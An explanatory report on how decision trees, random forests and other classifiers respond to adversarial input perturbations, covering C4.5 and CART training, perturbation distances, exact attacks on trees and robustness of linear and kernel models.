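# Decision trees and random forests under adversarial perturbation, compared with other classifiers

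## What decision trees, random forests and adversarial perturbations are

A decision tree is a classifier that sorts cases into classes using a sequence of simple tests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. An algorithm builds both kinds of classifier from past cases whose classes, or labels, are already known, and the finished classifier then labels new cases. Trees and forests are common on tabular data, where each case is a row of numbers or categories called features (or attributes), and they are often used in fraud and intrusion detection.

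In some applications, such as fraud detection, people can profit from a classifier's mistakes. A fraudster who controls a few features of a payment can alter them slightly to try to make the classifier label the payment legitimate. This alteration is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered payment is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong. How small the perturbation can be depends on where the classifier puts the boundary between its classes, and trees form this boundary in an unusual way.

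### How a tree classifies

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide to trees in a popular Python library, includes a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. It starts with the test "is the petal width at most 0.80 cm?" A yes leads straight to class 0. A no leads to another test, "is the petal width at most 1.75 cm?", where yes means class 1 and no means class 2. Each point where the tree tests something is a node, and each end point, which carries a label, is a leaf. A threshold test compares one feature with one fixed number. (Trees that test a combination of several features do exist, but they are rare in practice.)

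Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a list of such comparisons, which together define a box, called the leaf box, with sides parallel to the feature axes. In the iris tree, the leaf box for class 1 contains every flower with a petal width above 0.80 cm and up to 1.75 cm, whatever its other measurements. The boxes fill the whole input space without overlapping, and every input in a box gets the same label. So flowers with petals 0.81 and 1.74 cm wide get the same label, while flowers with petals 1.74 and 1.76 cm wide get different ones.

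### How C4.5 chooses its tests

C4.5 is an algorithm for growing such trees. Ross Quinlan published it in 1993 as an extension of his earlier ID3, which handled only categorical features. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that C4.5 is still widely used. J48 is the version of C4.5 in Weka, a free machine-learning package, and it can generate pruned or unpruned trees, according to *Weka_classifier_trees*, a manual page for Weka's R interface, RWeka. Many security papers that report on "J48" are therefore reporting on C4.5.

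The algorithm builds the tree from the top down. It picks a test, splits the training cases by outcome, and repeats this on each subset. It stops and makes a leaf when all the cases in a subset belong to one class, when too few cases remain, or when no test separates the classes better than chance. For a numeric feature, it sorts the cases by value and considers a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values.

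To rank the candidates C4.5 uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set is. Let D be a set of cases, |D| the number of cases in it, and pⱼ the share that belongs to class j. Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, gives the entropy as

Info(D) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

which is 0 for a set with a single class and 1 for an even mixture of two. The information gain of a test T, which divides D into subsets D₁, D₂ and so on, is the drop in entropy that the test brings about:

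Gain(D, T) = Info(D) − Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × Info(Dᵢ)

Gain alone has a flaw: it favours tests with many outcomes. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which grows with the number of outcomes:

Split(D, T) = −Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × log₂(|Dᵢ| / |D|)

Gain ratio = Gain(D, T) / Split(D, T)

For example, a tree might be trained on eight payments with amounts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The four from 0.6 to 0.9 are fraudulent and the other four are legitimate, so the entropy of the whole set is 1. The threshold midway between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the test "is the amount at most 0.5?" The yes side contains three legitimate payments and has entropy 0. The no side contains four fraudulent payments and one legitimate one, and has entropy 0.722. The gain is 1 − (5/8 × 0.722) = 0.549. The split information for a split into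 three and five is 0.954, so the gain ratio is 0.549 / 0.954 = 0.575. Every other threshold on the amount gives a lower gain ratio.

If every payment has a different account number, splitting on the account number puts each payment in its own subset. The gain is then 1, the highest possible, but the test is useless for new payments. Its split information is log₂ 8 = 3, which reduces its gain ratio to 0.33. Conversely, a nearly worthless test can have a high gain ratio because its split information is tiny, so C4.5 compares gain ratios only among tests whose gain is at least average.

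In Release 8 of C4.5, Quinlan changed the algorithm to choose the threshold within a feature by plain gain and to use gain ratio only to choose between features. The usual description, including the one in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, has it choose the threshold by gain ratio too. Release 8 also penalizes numeric features because they can place a threshold anywhere. If a feature takes N distinct values in the set D, the program subtracts log₂(N − 1) / |D| from its gain. For eight payments with eight distinct amounts, the penalty is 0.351 out of a gain of 0.549. For 8,000 payments with 8,000 distinct amounts, it falls to about 0.002. J48 also applies this penalty unless the user switches it off.

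### Pruning, and how CART differs

A tree that grows until every leaf is pure will fit the noise in its training data, including cases recorded or labelled wrongly. Pruning removes branches that contribute little and puts leaves in their place.

C4.5 does this with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the error at each leaf, which Wu, Kumar and colleagues (2008) describe in *Top 10 algorithms in data mining*. For a leaf that gets E of its N training cases wrong, C4.5 replaces the observed error rate, E/N, with the upper confidence limit of a binomial probability, at a default confidence setting of 0.25. For the leaf with three legitimate payments and no errors, that limit is about 0.37, or 1.1 expected errors. For the leaf with five payments and one error, it is about 0.45, or 2.3 expected errors. A single leaf in place of the split would hold eight payments with four errors, or about 5.4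 expected errors by the same calculation. The two leaves together have only 3.4, so C4.5 keeps the split. It repeats this comparison from the leaves to the root, and also checks whether one of a subtree's own branches could replace the whole subtree.

Weka keeps the 0.25 setting in J48 and requires at least two training cases per leaf by default. It also offers reduced-error pruning, which sets aside part of the training data (a third by default) and uses it to decide what to prune. These settings affect the number and size of a tree's leaf boxes, so attacks on "J48" in two papers may target rather different trees.

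CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, is the main alternative to C4.5, and scikit-learn's trees are an optimised version of it. Its tests always have two outcomes, whereas C4.5 can give a categorical feature one branch per value. CART usually ranks tests by Gini impurity rather than entropy. In the notation of the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, the impurity of a set is 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², and the best test is the one that lowers it most. For the eight payments, the impurity starts at 0.5, and the threshold of 0.5 lowers the weighted average to 0.2. This is the best available test under both Gini impurity and entropy. For pruning, CART minimises R(T) + α × (number of leaves), where R(T) is the tree's error and α is the penalty for each extra leaf. It sets α by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the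 rest). The two algorithms also treat missing values differently. These differences have little effect on the shape of the decision boundary, because both algorithms produce leaf boxes on numeric features.

### Random forests and boosted trees

A single tree depends heavily on the particular cases it was trained on. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proposed growing many trees with some randomness in each and combining their predictions by vote. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, drawn from the training set with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third are left out. At each node, the algorithm selects a test using only a small random group of features. In Breiman's experiments, the group had either one feature or roughly log₂ M + 1, where M is the total number of features. For a dataset with 34 features, the formula gives six. The trees grow to full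 size by the CART method, without pruning.

Why hobble the trees like this? Breiman derived an upper bound on a forest's error rate on ordinary new cases:

error ≤ ρ̄ (1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, meaning the average lead in votes of the right class over the wrong class with the most votes, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees. Voting helps when the trees make different mistakes. With s at 0.6, lowering ρ̄ from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the bound from 0.36 to 0.18. The bound is loose, as Breiman acknowledged, and it applies to inputs that arise by chance, not to inputs chosen by an adversary.

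A random forest can combine its trees' predictions in two ways. In Breiman's definition, each tree casts one vote. Many implementations instead average the class proportions in the leaves that the input reaches, which can give a different result. For example, if three trees estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a majority vote classifies it as legitimate, but averaging classifies it as fraudulent, with a probability of 0.57. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, cover both methods with one definition, in which every leaf holds a score for each class and the ensemble adds up the scores across trees and outputs the class with the highest total.

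Boosting also builds an ensemble of trees, but it trains them in sequence, each one correcting the sum of the earlier ones. AdaBoost, the method Breiman compared his forests with, reweights the training cases in each round according to the ensemble's results so far. XGBoost, a popular newer system, fits each new tree to the remaining errors. In a boosted ensemble for two classes, every leaf holds a positive or negative number, and the label depends on whether the sum over all trees is above zero. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, point out that a random forest also fits this description, so an attack on sums of trees works on both.

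### The other classifiers

Four other kinds of classifier appear in the comparisons with trees. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. This boundary is flat in the basic form, but it can curve with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) stores the training cases and gives a new input the most common label among the k closest. A neural network passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

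### Measuring a perturbation

To call a perturbation small, one needs a way to measure it. Four distances are standard in this literature. Writing δᵢ for the change to feature i:

- L0 is the number of features that change at all.
- L1 is Σᵢ |δᵢ|, the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- L2 is √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the old input and the new.
- L∞ is maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the size of the largest single change.

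They can disagree about which of several perturbations is the smallest. Start with an input whose three features are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and alter it in three different ways:

| Change to the three features | New input | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| +0.3, 0, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

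The single large change is the smallest under L0 and L1, the pair of changes is the smallest under L2, and the change that touches every feature a little is the smallest under L∞. An attacker who minimises L0 will tend to alter a few features drastically, while one who minimises L∞ will spread slight changes over all of them. Which is realistic depends on the application. L0 is a sensible measure if each altered field adds another chance of discovery. L∞ makes more sense for the pixels of an image, where a faint change all over may escape notice. Kantchelian and colleagues note that L∞ is not useful for yes-or-no features, because every change has size 1.

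Every distance except L0 also depends on the features' units. If one feature counts bytes and another is a fraction, the byte count will dominate the distance. Yang and colleagues scale all their features to run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.1 means a tenth of a feature's range.

Given a distance, the robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. For a classifier f and an input x, Yang and colleagues write it as

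ρ(f, x) = min { ‖x − x′‖ : f(x) ≠ f(x′) }

that is, the distance from x to the nearest input x′ with a different label. In the one-test tree for payments, a fraudulent payment with an amount of 0.6 has a robustness radius of 0.1 in L1, L2 and L∞, since lowering the amount to 0.5 makes it "legitimate". In L0 the radius is 1.

Finding the robustness radius for a large ensemble can take too long, so researchers often report the perturbations that some attack actually found. The average size of these perturbations is called the empirical robustness. It equals the average robustness radius if the attack is exact, meaning guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With any other attack it is only an upper bound on that average, and a large value may mean that the classifier is robust or just that the attack is weak. Yang and colleagues average over correctly classified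 inputs only, so that classifiers with different error rates can be compared more fairly. Empirical robustness still needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy, because a worthless classifier that labels every payment legitimate can never be made to change its answer.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both without perturbation and under every perturbation up to a fixed size r. Yang and colleagues call the corresponding probability "astuteness". Estimates made with an inexact attack can be too high, because the attack may miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification.

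Empirical robustness and robust accuracy can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose two classifiers both get the same four inputs right. The first has robustness radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the second has a radius of 0.25 on each input. Empirical robustness, the average radius, is 0.3 for the first and 0.25 for the second. But at r = 0.2, robust accuracy is 25% for the first and 100% for the second.

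### What counts as an attack, and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning attacks from evasion attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by adding mislabelled payments to the data the tree learns from. This report uses "adversarial perturbations" to mean evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the inputs that an already trained classifier has to label.

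Sensitivity to changes in the training data is easily confused with sensitivity to changes in the input when discussing decision trees, because trees have an old reputation for instability. Wu and colleagues observe that leaving out one of 20,000 training cases often changes the tree that C4.5 builds. This observation concerns training and does not measure how far an input must move before a finished tree gives it another label.

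Random noise, unlike an adversarial perturbation, is not chosen to change the label. If a recording error shifts the payment of 0.6 by 0.1, it is as likely to raise the amount, which leaves the label the same, as to lower it. An attacker who knows the threshold always lowers it. Breiman described forests as relatively robust to outliers and noise, but a classifier can handle random errors well and still have a small robustness radius.

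The attacks available to an attacker depend on how much they know about the classifier. With white-box access, they know everything about it, including every threshold and leaf. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST justifies assuming it as a way to test against the worst case. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The output may be a score, such as the share of trees that voted for fraud, or just the final label, which gives the attacker much less information. Grey-box access covers the range in between. For example, an attacker might know which features the system uses and have similar data, but not have the model itself. NIST considers this case important in cybersecurity and finance, where systems compute features from raw records before passing them to a classifier.

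An attacker without access to the target model can also mount a transfer attack by training a substitute, or surrogate, model and giving the target inputs that were perturbed to fool the surrogate. The attack's success depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are, so a failed transfer attack does not show that the target has a large robustness radius.

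## How a small change defeats a single decision tree

Because every input in a leaf box gets the same label, a tree's output can change only at the edge of a box, and any change there is abrupt. scikit-learn calls this a piecewise constant approximation. If the tree reports class proportions, a payment very close to the edge of a box gets the same score as one in the middle, so the score doesn't show how easily the payment's label could change.

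Many attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the model's output to find a direction that changes the label. These attacks don't work on a single tree because the slope is zero inside each leaf box. But an attacker with white-box access can read the tree's thresholds to find where the label changes.

### A worked example

A simple example tree has two features, x₁ and x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1. The root tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.50. If not, the tree assigns label B. If so, it tests whether x₂ ≤ 0.30, assigning label A if that is true and B otherwise. The tree therefore has one leaf box with label A and two with label B.

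The point (0.46, 0.20) passes both tests and gets label A. An attacker who wants label B can aim for either of the B boxes:

| B leaf | Cheapest change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0.50 | raise x₁ from 0.46 to just over 0.50 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ > 0.30 | raise x₂ from 0.20 to just over 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two changes are the same size in L0, but raising x₁ is the smaller change in L1, L2 and L∞. The robustness radius of the point is therefore 0.04 in those three distances. The change actually has to be slightly larger than 0.04, since a point with x₁ at exactly 0.50 still passes the test. In 32-bit arithmetic the next number after 0.50 is larger by about 0.00000006, so the difference rarely matters.

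Changing the label from B to A can be harder. The point (0.58, 0.36) has label B, and the only A box requires x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.30. The attacker must lower x₁ by 0.08 and x₂ by 0.06, a change of 2 in L0, 0.14 in L1, 0.10 in L2 and 0.08 in L∞.

A point close to a threshold is not always easy to attack. The point (0.49, 0.60) is only 0.01 from the threshold on x₁, but crossing that threshold leads to another box with label B. To get label A, the attacker has to lower x₂ by 0.30.

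### The exact attack

The same calculation works for a tree of any size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, start from the root, whose box is the whole input space. Each threshold test cuts a box in two along one feature. If the test is "is feature t at most η?", the left child keeps the part with values up to η, and the right child keeps the rest. Each leaf's box therefore has a range (l, r] for every feature, which includes r but not l.

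For an input x, the gap on a feature is the distance its value must move to enter the range:

- 0 if l < x ≤ r
- x − r if x > r
- l − x if x ≤ l

The attack works out the gaps for every leaf with a different label, combines them into a distance, and keeps the smallest result:

```
best ← infinity
visit(root, box with the range (−∞, ∞] for every feature)

visit(node, box):
    if node is a leaf:
        if label(node) ≠ label(x):
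            for each feature t:
                gap[t] ← distance from x[t] to the box's range for t
            best ← min(best, size of gap in the chosen distance)
    else:
        t, η ← the feature and threshold tested at node
        visit(left child,  box with the upper end for t cut to at most η)
        visit(right child, box with the lower end for t raised to at least η)
```

For L0, the size is the number of features whose values lie outside their ranges. The count includes a feature whose value equals l, even though its gap is 0.

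Within one box, the same target point is nearest in all four distances, because every feature outside its range has to move by at least its gap and no other feature has to move. The choice of distance can affect which box is nearest. Suppose reaching one box requires changing a single feature by 0.09, and reaching another requires changing two features by 0.07 each. The first box is nearer in L0, in L1 (0.09 against 0.14) and in L2 (0.09 against about 0.099), but the second is nearer in L∞ (0.07 against 0.09).

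Yang and colleagues reach the same result with a more general method, the region-based attack. It applies to any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions with flat sides and gives each region a single label. The attack solves an optimisation problem to find the point nearest to the input in each region with a different label, then takes the nearest of these points. A tree of depth D with L leaves has L regions, each with at most D constraints. Since these regions are boxes, the gap formula solves the optimisation problem directly. Yang and colleagues prove that the attack finds the smallest possible perturbation in L1, L2 and L∞.

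The attack is fast because it checks each box only once, however many points the box contains. Chen and colleagues show that with n nodes and d features, the procedure takes time proportional to n × d. A tree with 1,000 leaves and 30 features requires about 30,000 gap calculations, which a computer does almost instantly. Moving from a node to its child changes the range of only one feature, so a program can update the distance on the way down instead of recalculating every gap at the leaf, which makes the time proportional to n alone. A program can also skip any branch whose box is already farther away than the best leaf found so far, because boxes only shrink further down the tree.

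Because the attack is exact, running it once on each test input gives the average robustness radius and the robust accuracy at every perturbation size. In general, no comparably fast method exists for ensembles, because each combination of one leaf from each tree can form a separate region.

### An earlier heuristic

The first published attack on decision trees, in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), was less thorough. It starts at the leaf the input reaches, goes up to the parent node and searches under the other branch for a leaf of another class. If it finds none, it goes up another level and tries again. Once it finds one, the attacker changes the features tested on the path between the two leaves so that the input ends up in the new leaf.

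This search treats leaves as close if they share a recent ancestor, but such leaves can be far apart in feature space. In the worked example, the heuristic starts at the A leaf, goes up to the test on x₂, and finds the B leaf on the other side, so it raises x₂ by 0.10. The smaller change of 0.04 to x₁ leads to a leaf on the other side of the root, which the heuristic never reaches because it stops once it finds the B leaf.

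Yang and colleagues compared the heuristic with their exact attack on trees trained on nine datasets, using 100 inputs from each and measuring perturbations in L∞. The heuristic's perturbations were larger on every dataset, typically about twice as large. The difference was smallest on halfmoon, an artificial dataset with two features, where perturbations averaged 0.098 for the heuristic and 0.085 for the exact attack. It was largest on covtype, a dataset about forest cover, where the averages were 0.254 and 0.051, so the heuristic overstated the tree's average robustness radius about fivefold. A black-box attack, which used only the trees' outputs, also found smaller perturbations than the heuristic on eight of the nine datasets.

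L∞ may not be the fairest distance for judging the heuristic, which does not try to minimise any distance. In L0, it finds an optimal perturbation whenever the leaf next to the original one has a different label, because changing one feature is then enough to change the prediction.

Papernot and colleagues tested the heuristic on a tree trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its perturbations had an average L1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for those used against a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine. This gap does not mean that the tree was eleven times easier to fool, because the researchers set the attacks on the other three models to a common size rather than looking for the smallest perturbations that would work. The tree attack has no setting for size, so they could not match it to the others.

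### Why training puts thresholds close to the data

The usual methods of growing a decision tree ignore how far a boundary is from the training cases. They choose splits using information gain, gain ratio or Gini impurity, which depend only on how many cases of each class fall on each side of a threshold.

In the earlier example of eight payments, the best threshold lay between amounts of 0.4 and 0.6. If those two amounts were 0.499 and 0.501 instead, the gain and the gain ratio would be the same, because each side would still hold the same payments. But the gap between the two amounts would shrink from 0.2 to 0.002. When Quinlan added columns of random numbers to his datasets to test C4.5, he remarked that their distribution did not matter, since the algorithm uses only the order of a feature's values.

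As a result, training can prefer a fragile test to a more robust one. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points in two dimensions. A threshold on one feature classifies eight of the ten correctly, but all the points lie so close to it that an adversary could put every one of them on the wrong side. A threshold on the other feature still classifies seven correctly after any perturbation of the same size. Training on only the unperturbed points picks the first threshold because it classifies one more point correctly.

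The ten points are invented, but there is also experimental evidence that the choice of tests matters. Yang and colleagues trained trees on their nine datasets with a rule that accounts for possible perturbations, and the average robustness radius rose on all nine.

### Where C4.5 and J48 place the threshold

After an algorithm has decided which two neighbouring values to separate, it still has to choose a threshold between them. Every threshold in that gap splits the training cases in the same way, so training accuracy is the same for all of them. But the choice affects how far each case is from the boundary.

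Implementations of CART commonly place the split threshold at the midpoint between two adjacent feature values, so it is the same distance from both. Minitab's *Node splitting methods in CART® Regression* states that CART always averages the two values, and scikit-learn's *sklearn/tree/_partitioner.pxd* does the same calculation.

C4.5 also starts from midpoints, and Quinlan's paper on Release 8 describes only this step, but the program then moves the threshold. According to Berzal, Cubero and colleagues, in *Building multi-way decision trees with numerical attributes*, C4.5 uses the largest value in the whole training set that does not exceed the midpoint, so every threshold in the finished tree is a value that occurs in the data. J48 does the same by default. Weka's *Class C45Split* describes the adjustment and adds that "C4.5 does this for some strange reason". Weka's *Class J48* lists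 an option to turn it off, "doNotMakeSplitPointActualValue", and Weka's *Class C45ModelSelection* confirms that this option leaves the split point unchanged.

In the payment example, C4.5 therefore moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Berzal and colleagues propose a third rule, which weights the two values by the number of cases on each side and here gives a threshold of 0.475. In a tree with just this one test, the three rules have these effects on the two payments nearest the threshold:

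| Rule | Threshold | Rise that makes the legitimate payment of 0.4 "fraudulent" | Fall that makes the fraudulent payment of 0.6 "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, as in CART | 0.5 | just over 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C4.5 and J48 by default | 0.4 | any rise at all | 0.2 |
| Berzal and colleagues | 0.475 | just over 0.075 | 0.125 |

The default rule in C4.5 leaves the legitimate payment with no margin and gives the fraudulent one the whole gap. This makes evasion harder here, because a fraudster who wants the payment labelled "legitimate" now has to lower it by 0.2. The same rule would help the fraudster if the fraudulent cases had the lower values. Suppose fraud is common on new accounts and the tree tests whether the account's age is at most some threshold. The oldest fraudulent account on the lower side may then sit exactly at the threshold, and the slightest increase in its recorded age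 would change the label.

The margin is certain to be zero only at the root, where C4.5 chooses the threshold using all the training cases. A node further down contains only some of the cases, but C4.5 still searches the whole training set for the final threshold. If a node separates 0.4 from 0.6 and a case in another branch has the value 0.47, the threshold becomes 0.47, and the case at 0.4 has a margin of 0.07.

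The rule also makes no practical difference when a feature takes only whole numbers and the two neighbouring values are consecutive. The tests "at most 3" and "at most 3.5" both separate 3 from 4, and an attacker has to change the value by one unit with either. The rule matters for finely graded features and for counts with wide gaps between neighbouring values.

We cannot work out from the arithmetic how much the rule changes the average robustness radius on real data. Berzal and colleagues were interested in readable trees, and they observe that their rule will usually not improve accuracy. The attacker also perturbs new inputs, which may lie at different distances from the threshold than the training cases do. A training case with no margin therefore matters mainly when many new cases have the same value or one very close to it.

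C4.5 also has an optional setting for "probabilistic thresholds" on continuous features, according to a University of Regina manual page for the program. When a value is close to the threshold, this setting blends the results of the two branches, so the score changes gradually. The final label still has to change somewhere, so an attacker can still look for the smallest perturbation that changes it.

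### Depth, pruning and reliance on few features

A deep tree can have many small boxes, including some that fit noise in the training data. Suppose the worked example's training data included a few wrongly labelled cases with x₁ around 0.445, and the tree added two tests to fit them. These tests could turn the strip of the A box where 0.44 < x₁ ≤ 0.45 into a B box. The point (0.46, 0.20) would then be 0.01 from a B box instead of 0.04. Pruning those tests would restore the original distance.

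A shallower tree is not always more robust. Adding a B box inside an A box brings the boundary closer to some A points, but it can also move the remaining A region farther from B points elsewhere. Pruning has the reverse effects. It may also remove a small box that was correct, and a large robustness radius does not help the defender if the label is wrong.

Quinlan's experiments show how much the settings of C4.5 can change a tree, although he measured only size and ordinary error. Over 20 datasets, the changes in Release 8 made the pruned trees 12% smaller on average and reduced the error rate by 4%. On a diabetes dataset, the average tree size fell from 128.2 to 44.0 and the error rate from 28.3% to 25.4%. Adding 20 irrelevant features to each dataset, half numeric and half categorical, raised the older release's error by 12% on average and affected Release 8 much less. Quinlan explained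 that the older release was more likely to split on a random numeric feature. In an adversarial setting, an attacker may be able to cross such a split without altering anything important, because the split has nothing to do with the true class.

Relying on few features makes a tree especially vulnerable in L0, which counts the features changed. Each input follows a single path, and an attacker can reach any leaf by changing at most the features tested on the path to it. If a leaf is directly below the root, as one of the B leaves is in the worked example, every input with a different label is one feature change away from it. In the iris tree from the scikit-learn guide, the first two tests both use petal width, so changing that one measurement is enough to move a flower between the three species.

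Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a related result for rule lists, which are trees where each test leads either to a leaf or to the rest of the list. Their theorem covers yes-or-no features and two classes, positive and negative. If the first rule predicts "negative" whenever feature 3 is present, an attacker can add feature 3 to any positive case that the list classifies correctly. The case then stops at the first rule and gets the wrong label, and one change is enough to cause this when each rule tests a single feature.

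The attacker needs more changes when rules combine several conditions. If each rule has at most l conditions and the first rule that predicts "positive" is number I in the list, the attacker in the theorem can make up to l + I − 1 changes per case. With two conditions per rule and the first positive prediction at rule 3, the limit is four changes. Hsu and colleagues point out that this limit is small for the short rule lists people use when they want a readable model. The damage grows with the number of positive cases, so a list can keep its error low under this attack only if the classes are very unbalanced.

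The theorem concerns how many features change and places no limit on how much a numeric feature changes. A tree that tests a single numeric feature always has an L0 radius of 1, but its L∞ radius can be large if the two classes lie far apart on that feature and the threshold is far from both.

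## How tree decision boundaries differ from those of other classifiers

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in feature space. Every wall of the box is perpendicular to one feature axis, so an attacker can cross it only by changing that feature. Most other classifiers have slanted or curved boundaries, which an attacker can approach by changing many features at once.

### The distance to a linear boundary

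A linear model for two classes, such as logistic regression or a basic support vector machine, gives an input x the score f(x) = w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant. The label depends on whether the score is above zero, so the boundary is the flat surface where the score equals zero.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so an attacker needs w·δ = −f(x) to reach the boundary. How far a perturbation of size 1 can move the score depends on the weights. The largest possible movement is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖ therefore moves the score by at most ‖w‖\* × ‖δ‖, which means that

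‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) gives this derivation, which rests on Hölder's inequality. Some perturbation always achieves the limit, so the right-hand side is the exact distance to the boundary, as a lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) confirms. The dual norm is different for each distance:

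- For L1, it is the largest absolute weight.
- For L2, it is the straight-line length of w.
- For L∞, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

For a linear classifier with weights (6, 3, −2) and bias b = −3, the input (0.50, 0.40, 0.27) has a score of 3 + 1.2 − 0.54 − 3 = 0.66.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Radius | Cheapest change to the three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 6 | 0.110 | −0.110, 0, 0 |
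| L2 | 7 | 0.094 | −0.081, −0.040, +0.027 |
| L∞ | 11 | 0.060 | −0.060, −0.060, +0.060 |

The L1 attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, the L2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the L∞ attacker changes every feature by the same amount. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, show the same pattern for a neural network that classifies images, where perturbations concentrate on a few pixels when the distance is close to L1 and spread over the whole image when it is close to L∞.

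The formula assumes that features can take any value. If the smallest change that alters the prediction would push a feature outside its allowed range, the true radius may be larger.

### What L1 regularisation does

Regularisation penalises large weights during training. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to zero, so the model relies on a few features. L2 regularisation penalises the squares of the weights, which usually leaves more of them nonzero.

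Concentrating a linear model's weight on a few features makes it easier to evade by changing only those features. Suppose two models each have 100 features and absolute weights that add up to 10, and both give an input a score of 0.5. In the first model every weight is 0.1, so the L1 radius is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The second has two weights of 5 and 98 of zero, so its L1 radius is only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The L∞ radius is 0.05 for both.

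Kantchelian and colleagues saw the effect in a digit-recognition test, where L1-regularised logistic regression was much easier to fool than the L2-regularised version, although both had a test error of 1.5%. They gave the same explanation, that small changes to heavily weighted features can produce large changes in the score.

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested linear support vector machines, trained with several different penalties, on spam and malicious PDF files. The spam attacker could add or remove any of 200 words, while the PDF attacker could only increase the counts of 114 keywords. As the number of changed features grew, the model trained with a penalty on its largest weight was the most secure. This penalty pushes the weights towards equal sizes. The result fits the radius formula, because the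 largest weight is the dual norm for L1 attacks.

L1 regularisation suits a defender who faces L∞ attacks because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the dual norm for L∞. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derive an upper bound on a linear model's accuracy under L∞ attack, and this bound rises as the sum falls. They find no similar benefit from sparse weights under L2 attack. However, a smaller dual norm does not guarantee a larger radius when two models give the same input different scores.

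The most robust linear model therefore depends on the distance used to measure perturbations. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, explain that when a linear boundary can separate the data perfectly, the most robust model has the smallest dual norm among those that give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The training algorithm can also affect robustness. They prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary gradient descent approaches the most robust model for L2. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, approaches the one for L∞, and sign gradient descent, which adjusts all weights by equal amounts, approaches the one for L1.

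### Curved and piecewise-linear boundaries

A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores an input by its similarity to the training cases:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Training sets the weights αᵢ, and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose there is one feature and two training cases, one of class A at 0.2 and one of class B at 0.8. Let their weights be +1 and −1, with γ = 10 and b = 0. The score is 0.82 at 0.3, 0.47 at 0.4, 0.24 at 0.45 and 0 at 0.5, where the label changes. A tree with a single threshold at 0.5 would give every point below 0.5 the same score.

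A curved boundary has no simple radius formula, but an attacker can estimate the radius by treating the score as linear near the input. The gradient, which lists how steeply the score changes with each feature, then replaces the weights in the formula. In the example, the slope at 0.4 is about 4.3, so the estimate is 0.47 / 4.3 = 0.109, compared with a true distance of 0.1.

A smooth boundary can still lie close to the data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found well-tuned Gaussian (RBF) kernel machines robust, but they cite an earlier study that found support vector machines with the same kernel fragile.

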